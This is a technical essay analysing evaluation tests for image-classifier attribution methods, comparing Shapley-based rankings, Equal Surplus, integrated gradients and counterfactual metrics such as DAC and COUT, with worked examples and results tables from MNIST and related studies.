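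**Equal Surplus** is another rule from game theory, which *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods* discusses in its search for alternatives to the Shapley value. It gives each pixel the rise it produces alone, plus an equal share of whatever remains. If Δᵢ is the rise from copying only pixel *i* into the start image, Δ the whole rise and *N* the number of changed pixels, then

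$$\text{ES}_i = \Delta_i + \frac{1}{N}\Big(\Delta - \sum_{j}\Delta_j\Big).$$

The second term is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect the order. In a patch test, Equal Surplus ranks pixels by the effect of changing each one alone in the original image of the 1, so it can miss pixels that matter only in combination.

Suppose the probability of 7 starts at 0.05. Copying pixel C alone adds 0.20, D alone adds 0.10 and E alone adds 0.15, while copying both D and E adds 0.45 beyond their separate effects. The Equal Surplus scores for C, D and E are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30, so the copying order is C, E, D, and the probability rises to 0.25, 0.40 and then 0.95. The Shapley values are 0.20, 0.325 and 0.375, so the order is E, D, C, and the probability rises to 0.20, 0.75 and then 0.95. The probability therefore passes one half after two edits in the Shapley order and after three in the Equal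 Surplus order.

The rules also differ greatly in the number of classifier runs they need. Equal Surplus needs 111 for this pair, one for each single-pixel edit plus the start and the end. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. Even Belahcen and Mussard's faster exact formula for the micro-game rule involves (*m* + 1)ᵏ combinations of steps for *k* pixels, or 11¹⁰⁹ here. They therefore estimated both kinds of Shapley score from 200 random orders, which takes about 22,000 runs for equal-split Shapley and about 218,000 for the micro-game version.

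### The results

| Ranking | AUC | Edits to reach 0.5 (K@0.5) | Edits to reach 0.9 (K@0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-game Shapley | 0.8928 | 4 | 6 |
| Equal-split Shapley | 0.8916 | 5 | 6 |
| Equal Surplus | 0.8761 | 5 | 7 |
| Magnitude | 0.5823 | 14 | 21 |
| Random (mean of 200 shuffles) | 0.1094 | – | – |

The three rankings that use the classifier all reached a probability of 0.9 after six or seven of the 109 changed pixels were copied. After twelve edits, the point at which Belahcen and Mussard display the hybrid images, the magnitude ranking had not yet reached 0.5. It still did far better than random order, which scored low partly because few of the changed pixels matter much.

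Perhaps the most surprising result is that Equal Surplus came within one edit of the micro-game ranking at both thresholds, using about one two-thousandth of the computation. On this pair, testing each pixel alone on the original 1 was nearly enough to find a good order. The joint effects may still account for most of the rise, but including them changed the first few choices very little.

The two Shapley rankings are close for a similar reason. Belahcen and Mussard report that the two rankings' top 25 pixels largely overlap, and the probability passes 0.9 at the sixth edit. Neither ranking can gain much on the other after that, so the result depends on the order of about half a dozen pixels. A method could order the remaining hundred poorly and its score would barely drop, as long as it placed the harmful ones late.

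### "3.5 times fewer edits"

Belahcen and Mussard's main result on MNIST is that the magnitude ranking needs 3.5 times as many edits as game-theoretic attribution to reach the target confidence. This ratio is correct for their own method (14/4 and 21/6) but less accurate for the other two methods.

| Ranking | Edits saved at 0.5 | Ratio at 0.5 | Edits saved at 0.9 | Ratio at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
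| Micro-game Shapley | 10 | 3.5 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Equal-split Shapley | 9 | 2.8 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Equal Surplus | 9 | 2.8 | 14 | 3.0 |

So "about three times" would describe the group better. Ratios of small counts can also change a lot with a single edit. One extra edit turns 14/4 into 14/5, which lowers the headline ratio from 3.5 to 2.8. The number of edits saved is more stable and easier to interpret. It is 9 or 10 at the lower threshold and 14 or 15 at the higher.

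The comparison suggests that, for this pair, a ranking should take the classifier into account, but it gives little reason to prefer the micro-game rule over other rules that do. The test also somewhat favors equal-split Shapley over magnitude, because equal-split Shapley averages over the same kind of hybrid images that the test uses.

### Where the plot probably stops

The plot probably ends well before 109 edits, based on the magnitude ranking discussed in the previous section. The rest of the table gives a better estimate of *B*, the largest budget plotted.

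The AUC is roughly 1 − (average K@τ)/*B*, so multiplying (1 − AUC) by the right *B* should give a number close to the edit counts at which the curve crosses 0.5 and 0.9.

| Ranking | K@0.5 | K@0.9 | (1 − AUC) × 40 | (1 − AUC) × 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-game Shapley | 4 | 6 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| Equal-split Shapley | 5 | 6 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| Equal Surplus | 5 | 7 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Magnitude | 14 | 21 | 16.7 | 45.5 |

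A plot that ends at 40 fits all four rows well. If it ends at 109 instead, each row's figure is about twice the number of edits at which the probability had already reached 0.9. One ranking's curve might have fallen back later and produced this mismatch, but all four are unlikely to have done so by about the same factor.

The magnitude row also gives an upper limit for *B*, if its curve does not fall back below a threshold after crossing it. The curve is below 0.5 up to *K* = 13, at least 0.5 from 14 and at least 0.9 from 21, so the area above it is at most 14.95 + 0.1*B*. The reported AUC puts that area at 0.4177*B*, so *B* is 47 or less. Since the plot must include the crossing at 21, it ends between 21 and 47, and 40 is a natural round number in the upper part of that range.

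A limit near 40 would also explain the dashes for the random ranking. If the classifier gives the fully patched image a probability above 0.9, the random curve must cross both thresholds by the 109th edit, but not necessarily within 40. Belahcen and Mussard may also have decided, reasonably, not to read a K from an average of 200 curves. The random AUC of 0.1094 also suggests a limit near 40, because over all 109 edits it would mean that a shuffled order needs about 97 copies on average to turn the 1 into a 7. Over 40 edits, it means only that the probability averages about 0.11.

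All this is an inference from the published numbers, and the exact value of *B* is uncertain. If the plot stopped at 40 and the four curves would have stayed near 1 up to 109, the full AUC would be about 0.96 for the micro-game ranking and 0.85 for magnitude, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.31 to 0.11.

### Is the micro-game ranking better than equal-split?

Belahcen and Mussard conclude that the micro-game ranking is the most efficient across all budgets. Compared with equal-split Shapley, it needs one fewer edit at a threshold of 0.5 and the same number at 0.9, and its AUC is better by 0.0012.

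If *B* is 40, an AUC gap of 0.0012 means the micro-game ranking's net lead, summed over every budget on the plot, is 0.0012 × 40 = 0.048. A lead of about five percentage points at a single budget would account for all of it. At *K* = 4, only the micro-game curve has reached 0.5. If it leads by more than about five points there, the equal-split curve must lead at some other budget.

**Sampling noise.** The number of possible orders is astronomical, and 200 of them give only an estimate of each pixel's score. Belahcen and Mussard report no error for these estimates, but a simple model gives a rough idea of it. Assume that each order contains one decisive pixel, which takes the probability from about 0 to about 1 when it is copied. A pixel's Shapley value is then the fraction *s* of all orders in which it is the decisive one, and the standard error of an estimate from 200 orders is

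$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{200}}.$$

For a pixel that is decisive in 10% of orders, the standard error is about 0.02. The 109 scores add up to about 1, so the average pixel scores 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.007. An average pixel is decisive in only one or two of the 200 sampled orders, so the middle and lower parts of the ranking are largely noise.

The top of the ranking is more reliable, but sampling error can still change the order. If two pixels have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is about 0.03, so they would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in four. Such a swap near the top could easily change K@0.5 from 4 to 5, or from 5 to 4.

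The model is deliberately pessimistic. If the probability rises over several edits in each order, each order gives information about several pixels and the errors are smaller. This is likely for the micro-game ranking, because its steps are a tenth of the size. Pixels that lower the probability add noise, which makes the errors larger.

Sampling noise also complicates the choice of ten steps. Belahcen and Mussard recommend increasing the number of steps until no feature's share changes by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.1 percentage points, for several increases in a row. This works when they can calculate the shares exactly, as they can with a few loan features. With 200 sampled orders, the noise on an average pixel could be around 0.7 percentage points, which would hide changes of 0.1 points.

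More orders would help, but the error falls slowly. Cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many, or 3,200. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) used 10,000 orders as its reference for Shapley values on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures. Two independent runs of that length gave almost identical maps. Those runs scored all 784 pixels, so 109 pixels should need fewer orders, but 200 still looks low for separating two methods that differ by one edit. An easy check would be to repeat both estimates several times with fresh random orders and see how often the micro-game ranking wins.

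The experiment used one pair of images, so even with perfect scores, the result would depend on this particular 1 and 7. Schut and colleagues' results on Fashion MNIST show how much a single image can mislead. Their method had an average area under the deletion curve of 0.057, compared with 0.216 for integrated gradients, where lower is better. But the scores for integrated gradients ranged from 0.003 at the 5th percentile to 0.785 at the 95th. Someone who tested only one of the easy images could have found no difference between the methods, or found that integrated gradients did better.

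Belahcen and Mussard already had the material for a larger patch test. To make average heatmaps, they took 200 test images of a 1, paired each with the most similar test image of a 7, and computed the attributions for every pair. The average maps again highlight the top bar and the upper hook. Patching the same pairs would add only about a hundred runs per ranking for each pair, so the whole comparison would take less computation than the micro-game scores for a single pair.

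Two hundred pairs would be enough to show how magnitude compares with the other rankings, but might not be enough to detect an AUC gap of 0.0012 between the two Shapley rankings. If the difference between those two had a standard deviation of 0.01 across pairs, its average over 200 pairs would have a standard error of 0.0007, so a true gap of 0.0012 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

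### Integrated gradients as a missing competitor

The experiment leaves out integrated gradients, the method that the micro-game rule approaches as its steps get smaller. To see why, let *t*ᵢ run from 0 to 1 as pixel *i* moves from its value in the 1 to its value in the 7, let *g*(*t*) be the probability of 7 at that point, and let *r*ᵤ(*t*) be the joint part of set *u* measured there. Belahcen and Mussard prove that, for a smooth function, pixel *i*'s share of this joint part tends to

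$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r_u}{\partial t_i}(\tau,\dots,\tau)\,d\tau .$$

A pixel's score is the sum of its shares over every set that contains it. Sets without pixel *i* do not respond to *t*ᵢ, and the joint parts of all the sets add up to *g*(*t*) − *g*(0). The sum of the integrals is therefore an integral of the slope of *g* itself:

$$\sum_{u \ni i}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r_u}{\partial t_i}(\tau,\dots,\tau)\,d\tau = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_i}(\tau,\dots,\tau)\,d\tau = (x_i^1 - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(x^0+\tau(x^1-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\tau .$$

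The last expression is the formula for integrated gradients, with the 1 as the reference image and the 7 as the image to explain. Using one step gives the ordinary Shapley value, and the result approaches integrated gradients as the number of steps grows. Belahcen and Mussard tested 1 and 10 steps.

Integrated gradients would have taken little computation to add. Schut and colleagues used 256 gradient calculations per image for it, compared with about 218,000 runs of the classifier for the micro-game ranking. If it did as well in the patch test, there would be little reason to use the slower method.

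Its performance is hard to predict. In the *x*₁·*x*₂² example, ten steps already cover nine tenths of the distance from the Shapley share to the integrated-gradients share, which suggests that the two rankings would be similar. A neural network may react differently, because its input pictures differ between the two methods. Halfway through integrated gradients, every changed pixel is halfway between its two values, so the picture is an even blend of the 1 and the 7. The picture halfway through a micro-game shuffle is speckled, because only about nine in ten of the changed pixels have taken between three and seven of their ten steps, and the rest have taken fewer or more.

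Schut and colleagues studied another family of methods that also ranges from the Shapley value to integrated gradients. Each method shuffles the pixels, divides them into groups, and moves the pixels in each group together along a straight line while collecting gradients. Groups of one pixel give the Shapley value, and a single group containing every pixel gives integrated gradients. On Fashion MNIST, eight groups of 98 pixels gave maps very close to the Shapley values. A single group gave maps with a larger squared error, measured against the Shapley values, than a blank map would have had.

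In their deletion test, the methods closer to the Shapley end of the family did better. They replaced pixels with zeros, starting with the highest-ranked, on about 1,000 images for each of three networks. The table gives the average area under the deletion curve.

| Ranking | Fashion MNIST, small network | ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
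| Eight groups (close to Shapley) | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Random | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

These figures do not show how integrated gradients would rank in the MNIST experiment, because erasing a shoe is a different task from turning a 1 into a 7. They do count against assuming that a ranking improves as it moves from the Shapley value towards integrated gradients. Belahcen and Mussard's result hints at such an improvement, but the evidence is one edit on one pair of images. Running the test on their 200 pairs with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and with integrated gradients, would show whether smaller steps help.

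## What have closely related image tests found?

The MNIST experiment did not include integrated gradients, but Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) had already tested it and four other attribution methods in a very similar way in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. They averaged over many images and all pairs of classes, whereas the MNIST experiment used a single 1 and a single 7. Every method improved when the counterfactual was its reference image, but on MNIST none of them beat the simple magnitude ranking.

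### Pasting the original back in

Eckstein and colleagues generate their counterfactuals with a cycle-GAN, which trains two image generators together, for example one that turns 1s into 7s and one that turns 7s into 1s. Training penalises the generators when converting an image to the other class and back doesn't reproduce the original, so a generated 7 tends to keep the slant and thickness of the 1 it came from. The researchers keep an image and its counterfactual only if the classifier gives the counterfactual a probability of at least 0.8 for the target class.

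The patching then runs in the opposite direction from the patch test. It starts from the generated 7 and copies pixels from the real 1 back in, until the classifier answers 1 again. To choose the pixels, the researchers set a threshold on the attribution map and copy everything above it. Lowering the threshold enlarges the copied area, which they call the mask. The DAC score, named after the paper's title, is the area under the curve of class change against mask size. If *x*ᶜ is the generated image, *x*ᴴ(*s*) the hybrid with a fraction *s* of the image copied, and *f* the classifier's probability for the original class, then

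$$\text{DAC} = \int_0^1 \Big[ f\big(x^H(s)\big) - f\big(x^C\big) \Big]\, ds .$$

A score near 1 means that a very small mask brought the original class back.

The best order can depend on the direction of patching. In the earlier example with pixels C, D and E, the best order from the 1 to the 7 is E, D, C, because D and E have a large joint effect. Going back from the 7 to the 1, restoring E removes that joint effect and lowers the probability of 7 from 0.95 to 0.35. Restoring D would then lower it by only 0.10, while restoring C would lower it by 0.20, so the best order back is E, C, D. A ranking with a good DAC score may therefore do worse in a patch test on the same two images.

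### The counterfactual as reference image

Eckstein and colleagues used MNIST and two other collections:

- **Synapses** contains electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, 128 by 128 pixels each. The classifier names the chemical messenger that the synapse releases. Human experts can't do this from the images, so they can't judge by eye whether a heatmap is right.
- **Disc** contains artificial pictures of simple shapes, in two versions. In Disc-A, the classifier says whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each picture shows two of three possible shapes and the classifier says which one is missing.

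They ran each attribution method twice, once in its ordinary form and once with the generated counterfactual as the reference. The ordinary form used only the real image, plus a black reference image where the method needs one. Besides integrated gradients, they tested DeepLIFT, which compares each network unit's activity on the image with its activity on the reference, and input × gradient, which multiplies a pixel's gradient by its value or, with a reference, by its difference from the reference. They also tested GradCAM, which scores coarse regions using one of the network's later layers, and Guided GradCAM, which sharpens that map with pixel gradients.

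The table gives DAC scores for a VGG classifier, a standard type of image network. Each arrow goes from the score for the ordinary version to the score for the version that uses the counterfactual.

| Ranking | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.43 → 0.79 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.51 → 0.91 |
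| Input × gradient | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 0.60 → 0.91 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.95 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.56 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.88 |
| Magnitude | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual reference did better in all twenty comparisons, in some by a wide margin. The reason is clear in Disc-B, where the class depends on which shape is missing and a method given only the real image will often highlight every shape in it.

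Magnitude ties with DeepLIFT for the best score in the MNIST column, even though it doesn't use the classifier. With a ResNet, a second type of network, magnitude came first on MNIST at 0.83, just ahead of integrated gradients at 0.82. But in Belahcen and Mussard's experiment, magnitude did far worse than the rankings that use the classifier.

One reason is the source of the counterfactual. Two people's digits differ in slant, position and thickness as well as in the strokes that matter, so many of the large changes between them are irrelevant to the class. Eckstein and colleagues say their cycle-GAN often makes only minimal changes on MNIST, which leaves fewer irrelevant changes that could rank highly by magnitude.

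Magnitude also scores higher because the horizontal axis covers the whole image. Suppose 100 of the 784 pixels differ and the original class returns only when all 100 are back. Any ranking that places the changed pixels ahead of the unchanged ones then scores about 1 − 100/784 = 0.87, even if the changed pixels are in random order. An ordinary heatmap is made without information about which pixels changed, so part of its mask covers pixels that are the same in both images. Much of the gain from 0.77 to 0.83 for integrated gradients on MNIST could come from not masking those pixels. The patch test removes this effect by ranking only the changed pixels.

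The synapse scores are better evidence that the classifier's gradients help, because magnitude also ranks the changed pixels first but scores only 0.63, compared with 0.75 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for DeepLIFT. For one pair of images, the resulting mask highlighted a subtle change in brightness in the gap between the two nerve cells.

The way Eckstein and colleagues process the mask also makes their scores harder to compare with those of a patch test. They fill small gaps in the mask, then apply a Gaussian blur of 11 pixels to avoid sharp edges where the two images meet. After that blur, a mask of one isolated pixel has a peak value of 1/(2π × 11²), or about 0.0013, so the hybrid would barely change. Scattered pixels therefore have almost no effect until there are many of them, which favours methods whose high scores form clumps. The paper gives only this blur width, which would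 spread a mask across much of a digit image 28 pixels wide.

On MNIST with the ResNet, GradCAM scored 0.44 with the counterfactual and 0.42 without, both worse than random at 0.46. The last convolutional layers of that network shrink the digit to a single cell. If GradCAM's map came from those layers, it contained no information about location.

Generating the counterfactuals also limits what the results cover. The 0.8 filter removes every image that the cycle-GAN failed to convert, and a GAN may learn only some of the differences between two classes. The method needs classes that look fairly alike, and Eckstein and colleagues don't expect it to turn a mouse into a tree. Each pair of classes needs its own cycle-GAN, so the ten digits required 45, each taking about five days on one graphics card.

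### Searching for the fewest swaps

Real images avoid these problems. Goyal and colleagues used two real images, as the patch test does, and ran a search to choose which internal features to swap.

Partway through the MNIST network, the digit is represented as a 4 by 4 grid of cells, each described by 20 numbers. The search tries replacing each cell of the first image with each cell of the second (16 × 16 = 256 possible swaps). It keeps the swap that most raises the log-probability of the new class, and repeats this until the new class is more probable than the old one. Unlike a patch test, which copies each pixel to the same position, the search can move a cell to a different position, so a bird's beak can replace another beak even if the two birds face different ways.

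| Images | Grid | Average swaps until the answer changed | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 × 4 | 2.67 | 17% |
| Sanskrit characters (Omniglot) | 4 × 4 | 1.46 | 9% |
| Birds, other species chosen at random | 7 × 7 | 7.4 | 15% |
| Birds, similar species | 7 × 7 | 5.3 | 11% |

Similar species took fewer swaps, as expected if the search replaces the features that distinguish them. The figure for Sanskrit may be low partly because the classifier was weak. It was only 66.8% accurate on new characters, compared with 98.4% for the digit classifier, so its answers may have been easier to change.

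The 2.67 swaps on MNIST are not comparable with the four pixel edits in Belahcen and Mussard's experiment, because each swap replaces all the features of a cell, and those features summarise a patch of many pixels.

The search is also greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. In the example with C, D and E, it would choose the same order as Equal Surplus and need three edits to pass one half, although two would be enough. So the averages in the table are upper limits on the smallest number of swaps.

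Trying every swap is slow on larger grids. A 7 by 7 grid has 2,401 possible swaps at the first step. Goyal and colleagues also tried a version that uses gradients to choose the swap. On the bird images, it found the same solution as the full search in 80% of cases, and the new class's probability was on average 92% of what the full search achieved.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) extends the approach by requiring the two swapped regions to show the same part of the object. This rules out swaps like one in Goyal and colleagues' examples, where another bird's legs replaced a bird's head. The method also searches several images of the other class, so it needs fewer replacements.

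### COUT grades the counterfactual

A patch test keeps the two images fixed and compares rankings. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, keep the ranking rule fixed and compare counterfactuals. They had built a generator called C3LT and wanted to know whether its counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer with few edits. Their measure, COUT (short for counterfactual transition), copies pixels from a generated counterfactual into the original image in batches, starting with the pixels that change most. It tracks the probabilities of the old class *c* and the new class *c*′:

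$$\text{COUT} = \text{AUPC}_{c'} - \text{AUPC}_{c}.$$

Each AUPC is the area under the budget curve for one class, calculated the same way as the patch test's AUC and averaged over all test images. COUT ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the classifier is certain of the old class until a fraction *s* of the pixels has been replaced, then certain of the new class. The area is 1 − *s* for the new class and *s* for the old one, so COUT is 1 − 2*s*. In this case, a score of 0.90 means the answer switches after 5% of the pixels are replaced. If the answer never changes, the score is −1. COUT therefore depends on both whether the counterfactual changes the answer and how few pixels it needs.

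Khorram and Li compared C3LT with several other ways of making counterfactuals. They used three pairs of digits (3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 6) and three pairs of clothing types from Fashion-MNIST. Their classifiers were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate.

| Source of the counterfactual | COUT, MNIST | Answer changed, MNIST | COUT, Fashion-MNIST | Answer changed, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 0.948 | 99.9% | 0.906 | 100% |
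| ExplainGAN | 0.927 | 99.7% | 0.858 | 99.8% |
| Adversarial attack | 0.471 | 99.8% | 0.251 | 100% |
| Contrastive explanation method | −0.253 | 46.9% | −0.080 | 62.0% |
| Region swaps | −0.557 | 23.1% | −0.363 | 14.5% |

An adversarial attack alters an image only to fool the classifier, not to make it look like the new class. The attack changed the answer nearly every time, but its COUT on MNIST was half that of C3LT. So COUT can distinguish between methods that change the answer about equally often.

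The low figures for Goyal and colleagues' region swaps are odd, because their search is supposed to continue until the classifier's answer changes. A likely explanation is that the search swaps features inside the network rather than pixels. Goyal and colleagues also paste the matching pixel patches into a composite picture, but only as an illustration, and the classifier may not treat it like the edited features. If Khorram and Li scored these composites, the low figures are weak evidence about how well the search itself works.

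Some of the published areas are also hard to explain. The probabilities of two classes can't add up to more than 1, so their areas over the same images can't either. But the areas for the adversarial attack on Fashion-MNIST are 0.732 and 0.481, which add up to 1.213. The outputs may not all be ordinary probabilities, or the two areas may come from different images. The large differences in the table are probably still reliable, but the small ones may not be.

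Small differences in COUT also call for caution because the score depends on the order in which pixels are copied. COUT uses the magnitude ranking, except for generators such as ExplainGAN that supply their own mask. In Belahcen and Mussard's experiment, the halfway point came at 14 pixels with the magnitude ranking and at 4 with the micro-game ranking. If the answer had switched abruptly at those points, the same pair of images would have a COUT over all 784 pixels of 0.964 with the magnitude ranking and 0.990 with the micro-game ranking. That difference of 0.026 is slightly larger than the gap between C3LT and ExplainGAN on MNIST.

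### COUT scores of recent generators

Most newer generators use diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's gradients to steer those steps towards a target class. The paper reports COUT on photographs and collects published scores for older generators. The strongest of these is RCSB, introduced in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024).

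| Dataset and classes | MaskDiME | RCSB | Best other generator listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, sorrel horse and zebra | 0.85 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet, Persian and Egyptian cat | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, cougar and cheetah | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| CelebA faces, smile | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| CelebA faces, age | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, smile | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, age | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
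| BDD100K street scenes, drive on or slow down | 0.85 | – | 0.79 |

COUT depends on the classifier as well as the generator. Guo and colleagues reused classifiers from earlier work. Sobieski and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) also used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and a DenseNet-121 for CelebA-HQ. Many of the scores come from different papers, so a gap of a few hundredths is weak evidence that one generator is better.

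COUT can differ greatly from a count of changed answers. In the horse and zebra row, the generator from Farid and colleagues scored −0.06, although it changed the answer for 88% of the images. A score that low suggests that the change often came late, after much of the new image was in place. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, so the classifier can label a half-patched horse as neither horse nor zebra, which moves the score towards zero.

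MaskDiME and RCSB both confine their edits to small parts of the image, which helps to explain their lead. RCSB uses integrated gradients to choose the area. It adds up the sizes of the attributions within square cells, keeps the cells with the highest totals, and repaints only those. In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, the repainted area covers 5% of the photograph. All the changed pixels then come first in COUT's order, so the counterfactual is complete once 5% of the pixels have gone in. If the classifier is nearly certain of the new class by then, COUT must be about 0.9 or higher, whatever order those pixels go in. A high score is therefore partly due to the attribution method that chose the area.

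MaskDiME updates its masks at every step, using the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients. Guo and colleagues also ran it on the CelebA smile task without any mask, and this version had the highest COUT in their comparison:

| Version | COUT | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.96 | 15.94 | 5.71 |
| Full MaskDiME | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.78 |

FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. The last column is the average number of facial attributes that changed, such as age or hair colour. The version without a mask had visible artefacts and changed twice as many attributes. Its strong edits changed the classifier's output quickly, but COUT doesn't measure whether the result looks like a face. When COUT is used to evaluate a generator, it should be reported with a measure of realism.

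### Other ways to measure sparsity

These results also show why some researchers count attributes instead of pixels. The two measures can rank generators differently by how limited their changes are. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, one version of an older generator called ACE changed fewer attributes on average than DiME, the diffusion generator that MaskDiME builds on (1.56 versus 2.63), but DiME had the better COUT (0.65 versus 0.55).

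Pixel counts work best when each feature has its own place in the image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, point out that features can overlap and some are global. In one of their examples, a classifier learns to recognise blond hair from photographs in which blond hair often goes with heavy make-up and with being female. A counterfactual that changes all three at once doesn't show which one the classifier relies on. Changing only the hair colour is a better test, even though it may alter more pixels than adding a little lipstick would. Their generator therefore edits one learned component of the image at a time, such as hair colour, wherever it appears.

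Simple distances between the two images have a similar weakness. Farid and colleagues report these distances but warn that unimportant image details can distort them.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) does not use COUT, although it tests on MNIST and compares its generator with C3LT. It measures how close counterfactuals stay to their sources by calculating an FID between the generated images and real images of the original class, using a network's features instead of pixels. It also excludes MaskDiME from its comparison because MaskDiME edits only a limited region, whereas changing the class in these tests, such as from frog to ship, may require changing the whole image.

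Their generator gradually changes an image from one class to another. In most of their examples, the classifier switches early, and the remaining steps make the picture look like a convincing member of the new class. This is a problem for any test that counts edits up to the switch, because the classifier may switch well before a person would.

### The tests compared

"Endpoint" in the table means the image that supplies the replacement pixels or features.

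| Test | Direction of patching | Source of the endpoint | What is ranked, and how | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch test (Belahcen and Mussard) | From the original class to the target class | A real image of the target class | Changed pixels, by the attribution method under test | The ranking, by K@τ and the area under the budget curve |
| DAC (Eckstein and colleagues) | From a generated counterfactual back to the original class | The real image from which a cycle-GAN made the counterfactual | All pixels, by the attribution method under test | The ranking, by the area under the rise of the original class |
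| Region swaps (Goyal and colleagues) | From the original class to the target class | A real image of the target class | Cells of internal features, by greedy search | The number of swaps until the answer changes |
| COUT (Khorram and Li) | From the original class to the target class | A generated counterfactual | All pixels, by size of change or the generator's own mask | The counterfactual, by the new class's area minus the old class's |

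## What does beating a random ranking show?

A ranking that reliably beats random order contains some information about which changed pixels matter to the classifier. The size of its lead is harder to interpret, because the random ranking's score depends on the classifier and the two images.

### Where the random curve comes from

After a shuffle, the first *K* pixels are equally likely to be any set of *K* changed pixels. The average over all shuffles is therefore

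$$\bar p_K = \binom{N}{K}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=K} g\big(x^S\big).$$

This formula doesn't use attribution scores, so the random curve is the same whichever methods the tester is comparing. In the first section's two-pixel example, A alone gives a probability of 0.25 and B alone gives 0.15, so the random curve at *K* = 1 is their average, 0.20.

The joint parts φᵤ from the MNIST experiment explain the curve's shape. A joint part takes effect only when every pixel in the set *u* is in place. The chance that *K* random pixels include all of *u* is a ratio of two binomial coefficients, which gives

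$$\bar p_K = p_0 + \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} \frac{\binom{K}{|u|}}{\binom{N}{|u|}}\,\phi_u .$$

The ratio is *K*/*N* for a single pixel, so the random curve is a straight line if effects add up. For a set of four pixels, the ratio is roughly (*K*/*N*)⁴, which stays close to zero for most of the budget.

### The same four pixels, combined in three ways

Suppose four of the 109 changed pixels determine the class, the other 105 have no effect, and the probability of 7 goes from 0 to 1. An informed ranking puts those four first.

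If the classifier needs all four decisive pixels, a random order succeeds only when it reaches the last of them. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, prove that the last member of a set *u* arrives on average at position |*u*|(*N* + 1)/(|*u*| + 1), which here is 4 × 110 / 5 = 88. If any one of the four is enough, the random order succeeds at the first, which by symmetry arrives at position 110 / 5 = 22 on average. If each pixel adds a quarter, the random order reaches one half at the second decisive pixel, which arrives at edit 44 on average.

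| How the four pixels combine | Edits to reach 0.5, informed | Edits to reach 0.5, random (average) | AUC, informed | AUC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four needed | 4 | 88 | 0.968 | 0.197 |
| Each adds a quarter | 2 | 44 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| Any one is enough | 1 | 22 | 0.995 | 0.803 |

The informed ranking is perfect in every row, but its AUC lead over random falls from 0.77 to 0.48 to 0.19. The ratio of edits is 22 in every row and reflects only how few of the pixels matter. If all 109 pixels contributed equally and independently, every order would give the same straight line, so even the best ranking would tie with random.

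One way to reduce this dependence is to run each ranking in both directions, highest scores first and then lowest scores first, and subtract the second AUC from the first. Hama and colleagues prove that this difference averages zero for a random order, whatever the interactions. In the example, the informed ranking gets 0.963 in all three rows. But the bottom of the ranking now counts as much as the top, and with only 200 sampled orders the lower Shapley scores are largely noise.

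A test can also include an upper bound, as Edin and colleagues' normalised score does. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing attributions with both a random order and the best order a brute-force search can find.

### What the MNIST random score implies

The random score also contains information about the classifier. If all four pixels were needed to change its answer, the random AUC would be about 0.003 over 40 edits, the likely length of the MNIST plot, because only 1.6% of random rankings would place all four in the first 40. Belahcen and Mussard report 0.109, about 35 times as much.

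If the probability for the unedited 1 was close to zero, more than one set of pixel edits must be able to change the classifier's answer to 7. Suppose every set consisted of four particular pixels and the probability jumped from 0 to 1 when any set was complete. The chance of completing at least one set can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so there would have to be at least 35 such sets. A less extreme possibility is that smaller groups of pixels raise the probability part of the way. If all effects added up, the random AUC over 40 edits would be about 0.18, so the reported figure lies between the two cases.

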